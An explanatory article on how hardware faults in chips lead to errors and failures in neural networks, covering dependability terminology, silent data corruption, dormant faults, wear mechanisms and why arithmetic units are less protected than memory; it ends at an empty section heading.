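# How hardware faults change what a neural network does: faults, errors and failures from chip to model behaviour

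## What do "fault", "error" and "failure" mean for a neural network running on a chip?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a very large number of multiplications and additions. These run on chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar accelerators. A chip can leave the factory with a defect or wear out, and radiation or an unsteady power supply can disturb it while it works. Many of these problems have no visible effect, and some stop the machine. The difficult cases are those in which the chip produces wrong numbers without any warning and the network keeps producing output.

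Dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably rely on a computing system, distinguishes between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near-synonyms in everyday English. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the field's most widely used vocabulary. Roughly, a fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong piece of a system's state, and a failure is an event in which the system's service goes wrong. For example, a wire stuck at 1 inside a multiplier is a fault. The multiplier's wrong product is an error, and so is every wrong number that the network computes from it. A failure occurs if a user then receives the wrong label for a photograph.

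### The arithmetic inside a network

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight and adds the products. It then passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation value, which becomes an input to the next layer of neurons. Weights come from training and stay the same from one input to the next, while activation values exist only while the network processes one input.

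In a small example network that sorts photographs of road signs, one neuron has two inputs, 0.75 and 0.5, with weights 0.5 and 1. The products are 0.375 and 0.5, which add up to an activation value of 0.875. The last layer computes a score for each label. "Stop sign" gets 2.5, and "speed limit" gets 1 plus this activation value, or 1.875. The network outputs the label with the higher score, "stop sign".

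Real layers have thousands of neurons, and a chip computes all their weighted sums in one operation, matrix multiplication. The weights form a table with one row per neuron. For each row, the chip multiplies each weight by the matching input and adds up the products. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons needs about 16.8 million multiplications each time it runs. A GPU spreads this work over thousands of small multipliers that run in parallel, so a defect in one of them affects only some of the products.

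Training sets the weights. The network processes an example, and a loss function measures how far the output is from the desired one. A backward pass through the layers then computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new examples. Wrong numbers can last much longer during training than in a finished network. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), a study of training large language models (networks that generate text) on damaged GPUs, points out that the computation uses a wrong activation value and then discards it, whereas a wrong weight gradient goes straight into the weights.

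### How a chip stores the numbers

A chip holds a number such as 0.375 as a row of bits, in a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign. The exponent bits set the scale, as a power of two, and the mantissa bits give the digits. For ordinary values the rule is

(−1)^sign × (1 + mantissa) × 2^(exponent − bias)

where the mantissa counts as a fraction between 0 and 1, and the bias is a constant of the format. In FP32, the 32-bit format, the bias is 127. There 0.375 is 1.5 × 2⁻², so the exponent field holds 125, or 01111101 in binary. Most formats reserve an exponent field of all ones for infinity and for NaN, "not a number", the value that a computer returns for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero.

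Shorter formats save memory and time at the price of range or precision.

| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Largest finite value | 0.375 after its top exponent bit flips from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.3 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 24,576 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 1.3 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 96 |
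| FP8 (E5M2) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 24,576 |

BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32 but far fewer mantissa bits, while FP16 has a smaller range than BF16 but more precision. FP8 has two common layouts, named after their numbers of exponent and mantissa bits. The last column shows how much the size of the error depends on which bit flips. In FP32, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.375 produces a 39-digit number, while flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the value by only about 0.00000003.

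A damaged circuit may also use a different number format from the network's stored weights, because chips often multiply numbers in a short format and add up the products in a longer one. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates. That GPU multiplies BF16 numbers and stores the sums of their products in FP32.

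### One stuck wire

Suppose one multiplier on the road-sign network's chip has a damaged output wire. The wire carries the second-lowest exponent bit of an FP32 product, and it stays at 1 whatever the multiplier computes. Engineers call this a stuck-at fault. For the product 0.375, that bit should be 0. The stuck wire changes the exponent field from 125 to 127, so the product comes out as 1.5, four times the correct value.

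The neuron's other product, from a fault-free multiplier, is still 0.5. So the activation value becomes 2 instead of 0.875, and the score for "speed limit" becomes 3 instead of 1.875. This is higher than the 2.5 for "stop sign", so the network labels a stop sign as a speed limit.

Avižienis and colleagues define a system's function as what the system is for, and its service as the behaviour its users perceive. A failure is "an event that occurs when the delivered service deviates from correct service", which in the example is the delivery of the wrong label. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. The 1.5, the 2 and the 3 are all errors, and one error turning into the next is called propagation. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, here the stuck wire.

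The definition of an error includes the word "may" because many errors never lead to a failure. If the neuron's second weight were −3.5, its second product would be −1.75, the correct sum would be −1.375 and the faulty sum would be −0.25. The neuron's function replaces both negative sums with zero, so the error disappears before the next layer starts. This is called masking. The faulty wire also doesn't always produce an error. For a product of 0.75, the affected bit is 1 anyway, so the fault stays dormant.

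The word "adjudged" is there because someone has to decide where to stop looking for causes. One can always ask why the wire is stuck, then why the metal gave way, and so on without end. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, an earlier report by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, calls the fault a concept that "serves to stop recursion" and grants that people will stop at different points. A repair shop may stop at "bad GPU", while a semiconductor physicist will want to know why the metal gave way.

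### The boundary decides which word applies

The same report gives a similar example. A short circuit inside a chip is a failure if the system is the small circuit where it occurs, because that circuit no longer does its job. The resulting stuck connection is a fault if the system is the whole chip. The two descriptions differ only in where the observer draws the system's boundary, the line between the system and everything it interacts with.

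For the road-sign network, placed in a car that brakes for stop signs, one can draw the line in at least four places.

| System | Fault | Errors | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip | wire stuck at 1 | product of 1.5 instead of 0.375 | the chip returns a sum of 2 instead of 0.875 |
| The network, as software | wrong sum received from the chip | activation value of 2, score of 3 | the label "speed limit" |
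| The chip and network together | wire stuck at 1 | all the wrong numbers above | the label "speed limit" |
| The car | wrong label received from the network | a missing stop sign in the car's record of the road | the car does not brake |

The chip's failure is a fault for the network, and the network's failure is a fault for the car. According to LibreTexts' *Tolerating Active Faults*, if a module's designer does nothing about an error, the error becomes the module's failure, and responsibility for discovering and handling the problem passes to the larger system.

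To study a model's behaviour, it is natural to treat the chip and the network as one system. The cause is then physical, and the failure is something a user can see. But hardware engineers mostly draw the boundary at the chip, so a result they count as a failure may never reach the network's users.

Whether a wrong weight counts as an error or a fault can also depend on whether the network is being trained or used. Avižienis and colleagues separate a system's development from its use, and call a fault that enters before use begins a "development fault". Training is part of a network's development. If a damaged chip corrupts a weight during training and nobody notices, the wrong weight is an error in the training run. Once other people run the finished network on their own healthy chips, the same weight is a development fault, and no test of those chips will find it.

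### Transient, intermittent and permanent faults

The 2004 taxonomy classifies faults from eight viewpoints, including whether the cause is natural or human, whether it lies inside or outside the system, and whether anyone intended harm. The paper lists 31 of the 256 possible combinations as likely. The stuck wire is a natural, internal hardware fault. It is a development fault if the wire was already stuck when it left the factory, and an operational fault if the metal wore out in service. Hardware faults can also be malicious. In the paper's example, an attacker heats a memory chip with a hairdryer to cause errors that defeat the software's security.

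How long a fault lasts matters most for what follows. In a 2023 post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, AMD engineers Sudhanva Gurumurthi, Vilas Sridharan and Sankar Gurumurthy link duration to physical cause. High-energy particles, such as neutrons, tend to produce transient faults, which happen once and disappear. Defects produce permanent faults, which stay until someone repairs or replaces the part, or intermittent faults, which come and go. Many intermittent faults come from marginal defects, which cause trouble only at certain temperatures, voltages or clock frequencies, or under certain workloads.

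The wire in the multiplier could have any of them. A particle strike might push it to 1 for one clock cycle and corrupt a single product. A slightly too narrow connection might delay its signal only when the chip is hot, so that products are wrong at some times and not at others. Or the wire could be permanently stuck at 1, which makes every product that needs a 0 in that position wrong.

A fault and the error it causes can last for different lengths of time. If a particle flips a bit in a stored weight, the strike is over at once, but the weight stays wrong until a program overwrites it, and the network uses the wrong weight for every input until then. The stuck wire, by contrast, is a permanent fault that produces short-lived errors, each lasting only as long as the activation values for one input.

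Authors use "intermittent" in different ways. Tyagi and colleagues class intermittent faults as permanent because the underlying defect remains even when its effects disappear. Avižienis and colleagues use the word for any fault whose activation can't be reliably reproduced, which includes both transient physical faults and hard-to-repeat software bugs. A 2025 engineering post from the social media company Meta lists load-dependent faults and overheating devices under "transient errors", though AMD's engineers would call them intermittent. The easiest definitions to remember are that transient faults happen once, intermittent faults happen now and then, and permanent faults are always present, but a figure for "transient" faults is hard to interpret without knowing which definition its source uses.

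### What can come of a hardware fault

Chip designers classify the outcome of a fault by whether the result changed and whether the hardware reported anything. The outcome depends on both the fault and the protection in the affected circuit. The simplest protection is parity, an extra bit that shows when one of the stored bits has changed, but not which one. An error-correcting code (ECC) adds more bits. A common kind can repair one flipped bit in a stored word and detect two.

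A fault that doesn't change the result is benign, or masked. If the hardware detects an error and repairs it, the outcome is a corrected error. If it detects an error but cannot repair it, the outcome is a detected unrecoverable error, and the program usually stops. A fault can also cause a hang, in which the program never finishes. The remaining outcome is silent data corruption, in which the result is wrong and the hardware has reported nothing. The Computer Architecture Today post calls this the worst possible outcome of a fault because it can have any effect on the software.

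The error from the stuck wire may well go undetected. ECC protects numbers in storage but can't check whether a multiplier computed them correctly, so the memory will store the incorrect 1.5 without reporting an error.

Tung and colleagues turned these classes into tests that a machine can apply. They took a gate-level model of a GPU, fixed one point in its circuits at 0 or 1, and ran a short program of additions or multiplications. They repeated this with other points and with 63 such programs. A run that took more than twice the normal time counted as a hang, and a hardware exception counted as a detected unrecoverable error. Otherwise, they compared the final contents of memory bit by bit with those of a fault-free run. Identical contents meant a benign fault, and any difference meant silent corruption. They found about 25,000 cases of silent corruption and about 28,000 detected errors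 and hangs, so nearly half of the faults that had any effect caused neither an exception nor a hang. These are shares of faults that the researchers injected, after screening out many that the test programs could not have reached, and they don't measure how often chips in service go wrong.

Here the boundary comes back in. Tung and colleagues compared the memory contents after a piece of arithmetic, which puts their boundary at or near the chip. In the version of the example with a weight of −3.5, the chip returns −0.25 where −1.375 is correct. That is silent corruption by their test, and yet the network's next step wipes it out and the label is right. Researchers who study networks have therefore needed a further distinction. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022)

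 reserves the name "critical" for silent corruptions that change the network's classification or detection, wholly or in part.

### Wrong, late, or without warning

A service can fail in other ways than by giving a wrong label. Avižienis and colleagues separate content failures, in which the delivered information is wrong, from timing failures, in which it arrives too early or too late. If a car receives the correct label "stop sign" two seconds after passing the sign, that is a timing failure. A halt failure occurs when labels stop coming altogether, and an erratic failure occurs when meaningless labels arrive at irregular moments.

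Any of these failures may be signalled, meaning that the system gives a warning, or unsignalled. Only a signalled failure gives the user a chance to respond. A car, for example, can slow down or hand control to the driver. The detection mechanism can also go wrong, by missing a failure or raising a false alarm.

Hardware outcomes do not map one to one onto these failures, because software between the chip and the user can change the result. A detected unrecoverable error often ends in a signalled halt, but if a spare chip repeats the work in time, the user may notice nothing. A hang may become a late answer once a supervising program restarts the job. Silent corruption that survives to the output normally becomes an unsignalled content failure, but it can become a signalled one if a program checks the numbers and finds an invalid value such as a NaN.

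The taxonomy also classifies failures by whether all users see the same result. Large services run copies of one network on many chips, so two people who submit the same photograph can get different labels if only one request reaches a damaged chip. These inconsistent failures are hard to diagnose because the next attempt will probably go to a healthy chip. Finally, severity depends on how the network is used, so a wrong label that is a nuisance in a photo album may be a catastrophe in a car.

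### The same words in other hands

Much of the literature uses these terms differently. Khlaaf (2023) notes in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that they lack consistent meanings across standards. The paper follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, which nearly reverses the order. In that standard, an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) calls "error" a "tricky term" that people also use for a fault, a failure or a mistake.

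Writers on hardware often blur the distinction between a fault and an error, treating an error as a fault that has become active. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes transient faults as "short-lived errors", and Meta writes of "hardware faults or errors" as one category. The distinction matters mainly when counting them. One stuck wire can produce millions of wrong multiplication results, so a chip's fault rate and error rate may differ by a factor of millions.

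In software engineering, a fault is usually a bug. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) classifies faults drawn from 1,059 code changes, bug reports and questions that programmers had posted online. In machine learning, an "error" is a wrong prediction, and a network's error rate is the share of test examples it gets wrong on fault-free hardware. Calling a wrong prediction a "wrong answer" helps avoid confusion with hardware errors.

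Khlaaf contrasts hardware component failures, which are random and have measurable rates, with software failures, which are systematic and come from the design. A network that confuses two road signs because its training photographs were poor will confuse them on every healthy chip, so replacing the chip will not help.

A wrong answer does not show that anything is broken. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that no network guarantees correct classification every time, so a misclassification need not imply a bug. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) adopts the service-based definition of failure and counts semantically incorrect text as a failure, but healthy language models produce such text too. Because correct service from a network is partly statistical, experimenters usually run the same input with and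 without the fault and compare the results. By that test, the stuck wire caused the label "speed limit", because the network would have answered "stop sign" if the wire had not been stuck. The test would also record a deviation if the stuck wire turned a wrong answer into a right one.

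## How can a fault lie dormant, and how does one failure become the next fault?

The stuck wire in the road-sign example holds one exponent bit of every product at 1. Products from 0.5 up to 2 still come out right, because that bit should be 1 anyway. In products from 0.125 up to 0.5, or from 2 up to 8, the bit should be 0, so they come out at four times the correct value. If all the products that a network computed on this multiplier were between 0.5 and 2, the network could run for years without an error from the stuck wire.

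Avižienis and colleagues describe the path from a fault to its consequences under the title "The Pathology of Failure". In medicine, pathology is the study of how diseases arise and develop. Here it means the mechanism by which any fault, whether transient or permanent, can lead to a failure.

### From one fault to the next

A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise. Fault activation means applying an input, called the activation pattern, that makes a dormant fault produce an error. Any input and weight whose product needs a 0 in the affected position, such as 0.75 and 0.5, will activate the stuck wire's fault. Most internal faults alternate between the two states, and the wire's fault may do so millions of times a second. An external fault, such as a particle strike, counts as active from the start.

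An error propagates internally while it stays inside one component, as when the wrong product makes the sum wrong within the chip. The chip's service fails when the chip returns that sum to the software, because the error has then reached the service interface, the part of the chip's boundary where it delivers results.

For the software, this failure is an external fault, and the same steps repeat until the wrong label reaches the car. Avižienis and colleagues draw the sequence as a chain that is open at both ends: fault, error, failure, fault and so on. The chain stops if the fault stays dormant or if something masks the error.

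The new fault may be transient or permanent, however long the old one lasted. One wrong label is a transient fault for the car, because the label for the next photograph may be right. If a chip stops working altogether, the server that contains it has a permanent fault.

The chain can also pass through people and documents. In an example from the earlier report by Avižienis and colleagues, the writer of a maintenance manual reasons badly and includes wrong directions. These directions are a fault in the manual that stays dormant until a technician follows them.

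### A core that returned 0 for 1.1⁵³

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers at Facebook, now Meta, traced such a chain in a working data centre. A program that decompressed stored files first computed each file's size, using a function that raises one number to the power of another. On Core 59 of one processor, this function returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, when the correct answer is 156. The same core correctly returned 142 for 1.1⁵².

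The program skipped files of size 0, so it left the affected files out of the output database. The application that needed them failed, and the query system reported data loss. The machine's logs showed nothing wrong. The defect in the core is the fault, and the operands 1.1 and 53 are an activation pattern. The 0 is an error, and returning it to the program is the core's failure. The missing files are the program's failure and, in turn, a fault for the application.

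Other results from Core 59 followed no obvious rule. It gave 0 instead of 1 for 1.1³, and 32,809 instead of 26,854 for 1.1¹⁰⁷, but it computed 1.1⁷⁸ correctly in each of three runs. The wrong results also seemed to come and go while the job ran in several threads. When the engineers ran it in a single thread, the same inputs produced wrong results every time on that core. They eventually reduced 430,000 lines of machine instructions to a 60-line program that reproduced the fault.

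Faults in a GPU can also depend on the operands, as the fault in Core 59 did, though that core was part of a general-purpose processor (CPU) and its job had nothing to do with neural networks. Before Tung and colleagues injected stuck-at faults into their simulated GPU, they checked which locations each test program's inputs could reach. For one representative program, the inputs could reach only 1,507 of 6,925 candidate locations. A stuck wire at any of the other 5,418 would have had no visible effect on that program.

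### Heat, voltage and load

Even with the right operands, a fault may stay dormant until the processor is hot enough. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) closely examined 27 faulty processors from Alibaba Cloud in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*. On one of them, a certain test program produced errors only above 59 °C, which is within the processor's normal range but well above its idle temperature of about 45 °C. Several days of testing at lower temperatures produced no errors.

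Heat also explained some stranger results. One core gave wrong results only when neighbouring cores were busy. The cores did not share the defective part, but they did share cooling, so the busy cores made the faulty one hotter. On another processor, a test failed only if a more demanding test had run just before it and left the chip warm. A third processor produced fewer errors after the engineers updated their testing software, because the new version was more efficient and generated less heat.

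Wang and colleagues used other cores to keep the chip hot, at a nearly constant temperature, and found that the tested core produced errors more often when it was busier. This helps explain why a program can use a defective instruction and still give correct results. On one processor, seven test programs used the same defective instruction, but only two produced errors. In general, the programs that failed used the defective instruction several orders of magnitude more often than the others.

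Tyagi and colleagues explain that when a defect slows a signal down, the fault may appear only at particular combinations of voltage and clock frequency, because the signal still arrives in time under easier conditions. They also note that training a large language model pushes chips close to their limits, which can activate defects that a factory stress test would probably miss.

### Why tests miss dormant faults

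Suppose that a fault shows itself in one operation in 1,000, at random. The chance that a test of n independent operations misses it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the probability that a single operation reveals the fault. For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. So a test that is long enough to produce one error on average still misses the fault more than a third of the time. A 99% chance of catching it requires about 4,600 operations.

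For rarer faults, a 99% chance of seeing the fault at least once takes about 4.6/p operations, where p is the chance that it appears in any one operation. A fault that appears once in a billion operations needs about 4.6 billion, which a multiplier running at a billion operations a second finishes in under five seconds. But *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least ten times as many defective chips, called test escapes, pass manufacturing tests as the industry aims for. Factories would catch nearly all of them if real faults behaved as the calculation above assumes.

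The formula assumes that every operation is a new, independent chance to activate the fault. A test that computes 1.1⁵² a million times on Core 59 only repeats the same trial, which doesn't activate the fault. Temperature causes the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose that the one-in-1,000 fault appears only on a hot chip, and that only one test session in ten makes the chip hot enough. The average rate is then one error in 10,000 operations, and by the formula, 46,000 operations give a 99% chance of detection. But if all 46,000 take place in one session, the real chance is about 10%, because nine sessions in ten don't make the chip hot enough. Making the session longer doesn't help. Reaching 99% would take 44 separate sessions, and if no session ever heats the chip enough, the tests will never find the fault.

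Testing every possible input isn't practical either. Two 32-bit operands have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion multiplications a second, trying them all on one multiplier would take about 585 years, and the test would cover only one temperature and voltage. *A Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Networks Approach for Predicting Silent Data Corruption* (2025) notes that defects in redundant or non-critical parts of a chip may become active only in specific operating states or extreme conditions.

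Even under the right conditions, some faults cause errors too rarely for a factory test to catch them reliably. The lowest error frequency Wang and colleagues measured was 0.01 per minute, or one every 100 minutes. If such errors arrive at random, a five-minute test has about a 5% chance of catching the fault, and raising that chance to 99% takes more than seven and a half hours. According to Mitra and colleagues, manufacturers often consider it impractical to test each chip for more than several minutes.

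### Elusive faults and latent errors

Avižienis and colleagues call a fault solid, or hard, if its activation can be reproduced, and elusive, or soft, if it can't. Their examples of elusive faults include memory cells that go wrong only when the data forms certain patterns, and timing problems that appear only under heavy load.

Whether a fault looks elusive depends partly on how much the engineers know. The fault in Core 59 seemed elusive until they found the operands that triggered it, and then it was solid. A rare fault can also be solid. If one pair of operands in a trillion always gives a wrong product, anyone who knows the pair can reproduce the error.

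Mitra and colleagues report that when Google sent selected suspect chips back to their vendors, the vendors could not reproduce any incorrect behaviour in 36% of them. Some of these chips may not have been defective, because Google's engineers sometimes couldn't tell which chip in a group was faulty and returned the whole group. But vendors also often can't run Google's full workloads, so they may never create the condition that activates the fault. Another 29% of the returned chips failed tests that they had once passed, which Mitra and colleagues attribute to defects that grew worse in service. A chip that passes a test may therefore have a dormant fault, or a weak spot that is not yet bad enough to cause errors.

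A dormant fault has not yet made any number wrong, whereas a latent error is a wrong number that nobody has detected. The stuck wire is a dormant fault while it is handling a product of 0.75. If a particle has flipped a bit in a stored weight, that weight is a latent error until some check finds it. Mitra and colleagues note that billions of clock cycles can pass between an error and the first visible sign of trouble.

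Dormant faults and latent errors call for different checks. Comparing the stored weights with a good copy will find the flipped bit but not the stuck wire. A test can find a dormant fault only by activating it. The literature doesn't always distinguish "dormant" from "latent". For example, Tyagi and colleagues write of "latent defects", which are mostly dormant faults in the vocabulary used here.

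### Several faults at once

A common defence against faults is to do the same work several times and compare the results. Suppose three chips label each road sign and the majority wins. If each chip independently gives a wrong label once in 1,000 photographs, at least two are wrong on the same photograph only about three times in a million. If all three have the same weakness and go wrong on the same photographs, the majority is wrong once in 1,000, as often as a single chip.

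Avižienis and colleagues call faults independent if they have different causes and related if they have a common cause. Related faults tend to produce similar errors, which can't be distinguished by comparison, and the resulting failures are called common-mode failures. Running identical copies therefore protects against hardware faults only as far as the hardware fails independently. The copies need different designs to protect against a mistake in the chip's design. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* quotes an early version of this idea from an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner, who recommended having separate "computers" do the same calculation, preferably by different methods.

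There are good reasons to doubt that chips fail independently. In *Reliable Computing I*, a university lecture, Tahoori (2019) calls independence "a strong simplification", since chips may share a clock and a power supply, and a short circuit in one can bring down its neighbours. Every core was affected in about half of the faulty processors that Wang and colleagues found. Sometimes the cause was a shared part such as the cache, but in other cases each core had the same defect in its own circuits. Google has reported that processors rarely have several defective cores, and Wang and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from their better tests for problems between cores. They add that companies usually buy processors in batches, and that a whole batch may be vulnerable in the same way.

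A check can also share a fault with the thing it checks. SRE Weekly's *Issue #273* quotes a case from Google in which a core encrypted data wrongly. Decrypting the data on the same core reversed the mistake, so a test on that core would have passed. Any other machine produced gibberish when it decrypted the data. The encrypted data was a latent error until another machine decrypted it.

Masking can also hide the loss of a backup. Suppose one of the three chips breaks and now gives a wrong label every time. The other two outvote it, so the car still gets the right labels and nobody notices. But now both remaining chips have to be right. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is about two in 1,000, which is twice the failure rate of a single chip with no backup. Avižienis and colleagues warn that masking can conceal a "possibly progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy",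 so practical systems usually report disagreements as well as outvoting them. Tahoori similarly notes that if designers allow for one fault at a time and the first goes unnoticed, the next one creates a double fault that the system can't handle.

### Training damage as a dormant fault

A system can also introduce a fault into another system when it creates that system. Avižienis and colleagues write that the chain can run through "the creation or modification of a system", and they count the hardware that developers use as part of a system's development environment. Their account covers computing systems in general, but it fits neural networks well. The training system's service is to deliver a trained network, so it fails if it delivers one with a corrupted weight. That weight is then a permanent development fault in the network, and it may be dormant.

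Suppose the neuron in the road-sign network has a third input, which is zero unless there is snow on the sign. The correct weight for this input is 0.25. Just before the training program saves the network, a circuit with a stuck exponent bit changes the weight to 1.

In clear weather, the input is zero, so it contributes nothing whether the weight is 0.25 or 1. "Speed limit" scores 1.875 and loses to "stop sign", which scores 2.5. On a snowy day, the input might be 0.75. The correct weight would then raise the score for "speed limit" to 2.0625, and the network would still recognise the stop sign. The damaged weight raises it to 2.625, so the network answers "speed limit" instead. Snow is the activation pattern, so a test that uses only clear-weather photographs can't find the fault.

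More training may not repair the weight either. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the weight's input, so when the input is zero, the gradient is zero. In the basic training method, clear-weather photographs therefore leave the weight unchanged, and only snowy ones can correct it.

This fault is solid, because the same snowy photograph will produce the same wrong label on every healthy chip. It is also a common-mode fault, so three copies of the network on three separate chips will all give the same wrong label, and a vote among them won't reveal the error. Checking the saved file won't help if the program computed its checksum, a short number for detecting later changes, after the weight had gone wrong. The original hardware fault may be gone by then, perhaps because it was a particle strike that lasted a single clock cycle or because the owner has scrapped the chip.

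In a real network, nobody knows the correct value of each weight. Two training runs on healthy hardware usually end with different weights, because training starts from random values and processes the examples in random order. So inspecting a weight will rarely show that a hardware fault changed it. The clearest evidence would come from repeating the run exactly, with the same random choices, on healthy chips.

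The chain can also continue into other networks. Developers often train a finished network further for a new task, and a damaged weight may survive this if the new examples never activate it. Some also train a second network on the first one's outputs. If the damaged network labels snowy stop signs as speed limits, these failures become faults in the second network's training data.

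## How does a damaged or disturbed chip produce wrong numbers without an alarm?

A chip's circuits represent 0s and 1s as low and high voltages, and a wrong bit looks like a correct one. If a multiplier outputs 1.5 instead of 0.375, the next circuit adds 1.5 to the sum as usual. The chip can raise an alarm only if its designers added a circuit that checks the result, and designers protect some parts of a chip much better than others. Manufacturing defects, wear, slow signals and particle strikes can all put wrong numbers into the unprotected parts.

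### Defects and wear

Some chips leave the factory with a defect that the tests missed. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks*, Janusz Rajski of the design-software company Siemens EDA says silent errors usually come from resistive opens or weak transistors. A resistive open is a partly broken connection that conducts less well than it should. A weak transistor drives its output with too little current.

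Other chips work at first but have a fragile structure that fails early in service. For example, the gap between a transistor's gate and the neighbouring contacts is now so small that current may start to leak across it after the chip passes its final test.

Chips also wear out. Tyagi and colleagues name four mechanisms:

- In bias temperature instability, voltage and heat trap charge near a transistor's gate, which makes the transistor switch more slowly.
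- In hot carrier injection, fast-moving electrons lodge in the insulation under the gate and weaken the transistor.
- In time-dependent dielectric breakdown, this insulation gradually collects defects until current leaks through it.
- In electromigration, the current pushes metal atoms along a wire, which thins the wire in places and can eventually break it.

It isn't clear how many silent faults come from the factory and how many from wear. Semiconductor Engineering reports that about 80% of cases are believed to be factory defects that escaped testing. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Testing before deployment caught only a quarter of the cases. Another quarter appeared within two months of deployment, a further 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% after about a year.

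The error rate typically rose once a GPU had started to go wrong, and the vendor's analysis pointed to circuits whose electrical resistance had drifted under heavy use. These findings are better evidence of wear than late discovery is, because a factory defect can stay dormant for a year. However, they come from a small number of GPUs at one company.

### Paths that are slightly too slow

Many of these problems delay a signal without stopping it. At each tick of the chip's clock, small storage cells called registers record the outputs of the circuits before them. At 2 GHz, a signal has 500 picoseconds to reach the next register. If a path normally takes 450 picoseconds and a weak transistor adds 60, the signal arrives 10 picoseconds late and the register records the wrong value. The same delay would do no harm on a path that normally takes 200 picoseconds.

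Whether a slow path in a circuit causes an error depends on the numbers being calculated. When a simple adder computes 4 + 1, or 0100 + 0001 in binary, no bit carries over to the next. For 7 + 1, or 0111 + 0001, a carry has to travel from the lowest bit to the highest. If the last step is too slow, the register records 0000 before the carry arrives, so the adder gives 0 instead of 8, even though it still computes 4 + 1 correctly.

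Temperature also changes the timing, and not always in the same direction. Adam Cron of the design-software company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that defects in vias, the vertical connections between layers of wiring, might show up when a chip is cold, while resistive defects might show up when it is hot.

### Particle strikes

A high-energy particle can disturb a healthy chip by leaving a dense track of free electric charge in the silicon. If a memory cell collects enough of this charge, its bit flips. In a logic circuit, the charge can cause a brief false pulse, which matters only if a register records it at the next clock tick. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) also describes latch-up, in which a strike opens a current path that can destroy the device. Radiation does slower damage too, as charge builds up in the insulating layers over years.

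Particle strikes don't seem to cause most of the silent corruption that data-centre operators find. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Athens and Meta, describes this as commonly agreed for CPUs. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for GPUs in training runs at ByteDance. Every silent corruption that the monitoring system used there detected was reproducible on the same GPU, which points to a lasting defect.

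### Why memory has more protection than arithmetic

Memory is comparatively easy to check because it should return exactly what it received. The chip computes a few check bits when it writes a number to memory, then checks the number against those bits when reading it back. A common error-correcting code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. Chatzopoulos and colleagues note that such codes usually reduce performance only slightly.

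A multiplier produces a new number, so the check bits of its inputs don't carry over to the product. Parity, for example, records whether a number has an odd or even count of 1s in binary. The number 3 has an even count, and both 7 and 11 have an odd count. But 3 × 7 = 21 has an odd count, while 3 × 11 = 33 has an even one, so the parities of the inputs can't be used to check whether the product is right.

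The most general check is to do the calculation again. According to Tung and colleagues, detecting a wrong result this way takes twice the work, and correcting it takes three times. Extra circuits in an arithmetic unit can also slow down the whole chip, because these units help determine how fast the clock can run.

Designers also concentrated on memory because of particle strikes. According to Chatzopoulos and colleagues, protection has traditionally focused on these strikes, and arithmetic units are less susceptible to them than on-chip memory is. But defects and wear can affect any circuit, including the ones that designers left unprotected.

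Before running their experiments, Chatzopoulos and colleagues rated the parts of a typical CPU as follows.

| Part of the CPU | Usual protection | Likelihood that a lasting fault silently corrupts results |
|---|---|---|
| Data caches | Light to strong | Medium |
| Registers, buffers and queues | Weak to light | Small |
| Control logic | None to weak | Small |
| Integer arithmetic on single numbers | None to weak | Medium |
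| Floating-point and vector arithmetic | None to weak | Large |

Control logic decides which instruction runs next and where its data goes. A fault there usually crashes the program, so somebody notices. A floating-point unit mostly handles data, so when it has a fault, the program keeps running with the wrong numbers. Neural networks consist almost entirely of floating-point arithmetic.

Accelerators have a similar imbalance. Lei and colleagues found silent corruption from computation and memory, but none from communication between chips. They suggest this is because several layers of checks protect the links between chips, while the arithmetic circuits have fewer.

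Memory protected by an error-correcting code can still return wrong data. In one reported case, a GPU saved an intermediate value during training and later read it back with one bit flipped, and the code raised no alarm. Such a code also can't detect the error if a faulty circuit fetches intact data from the wrong address.

### Three million hours of simulated faults

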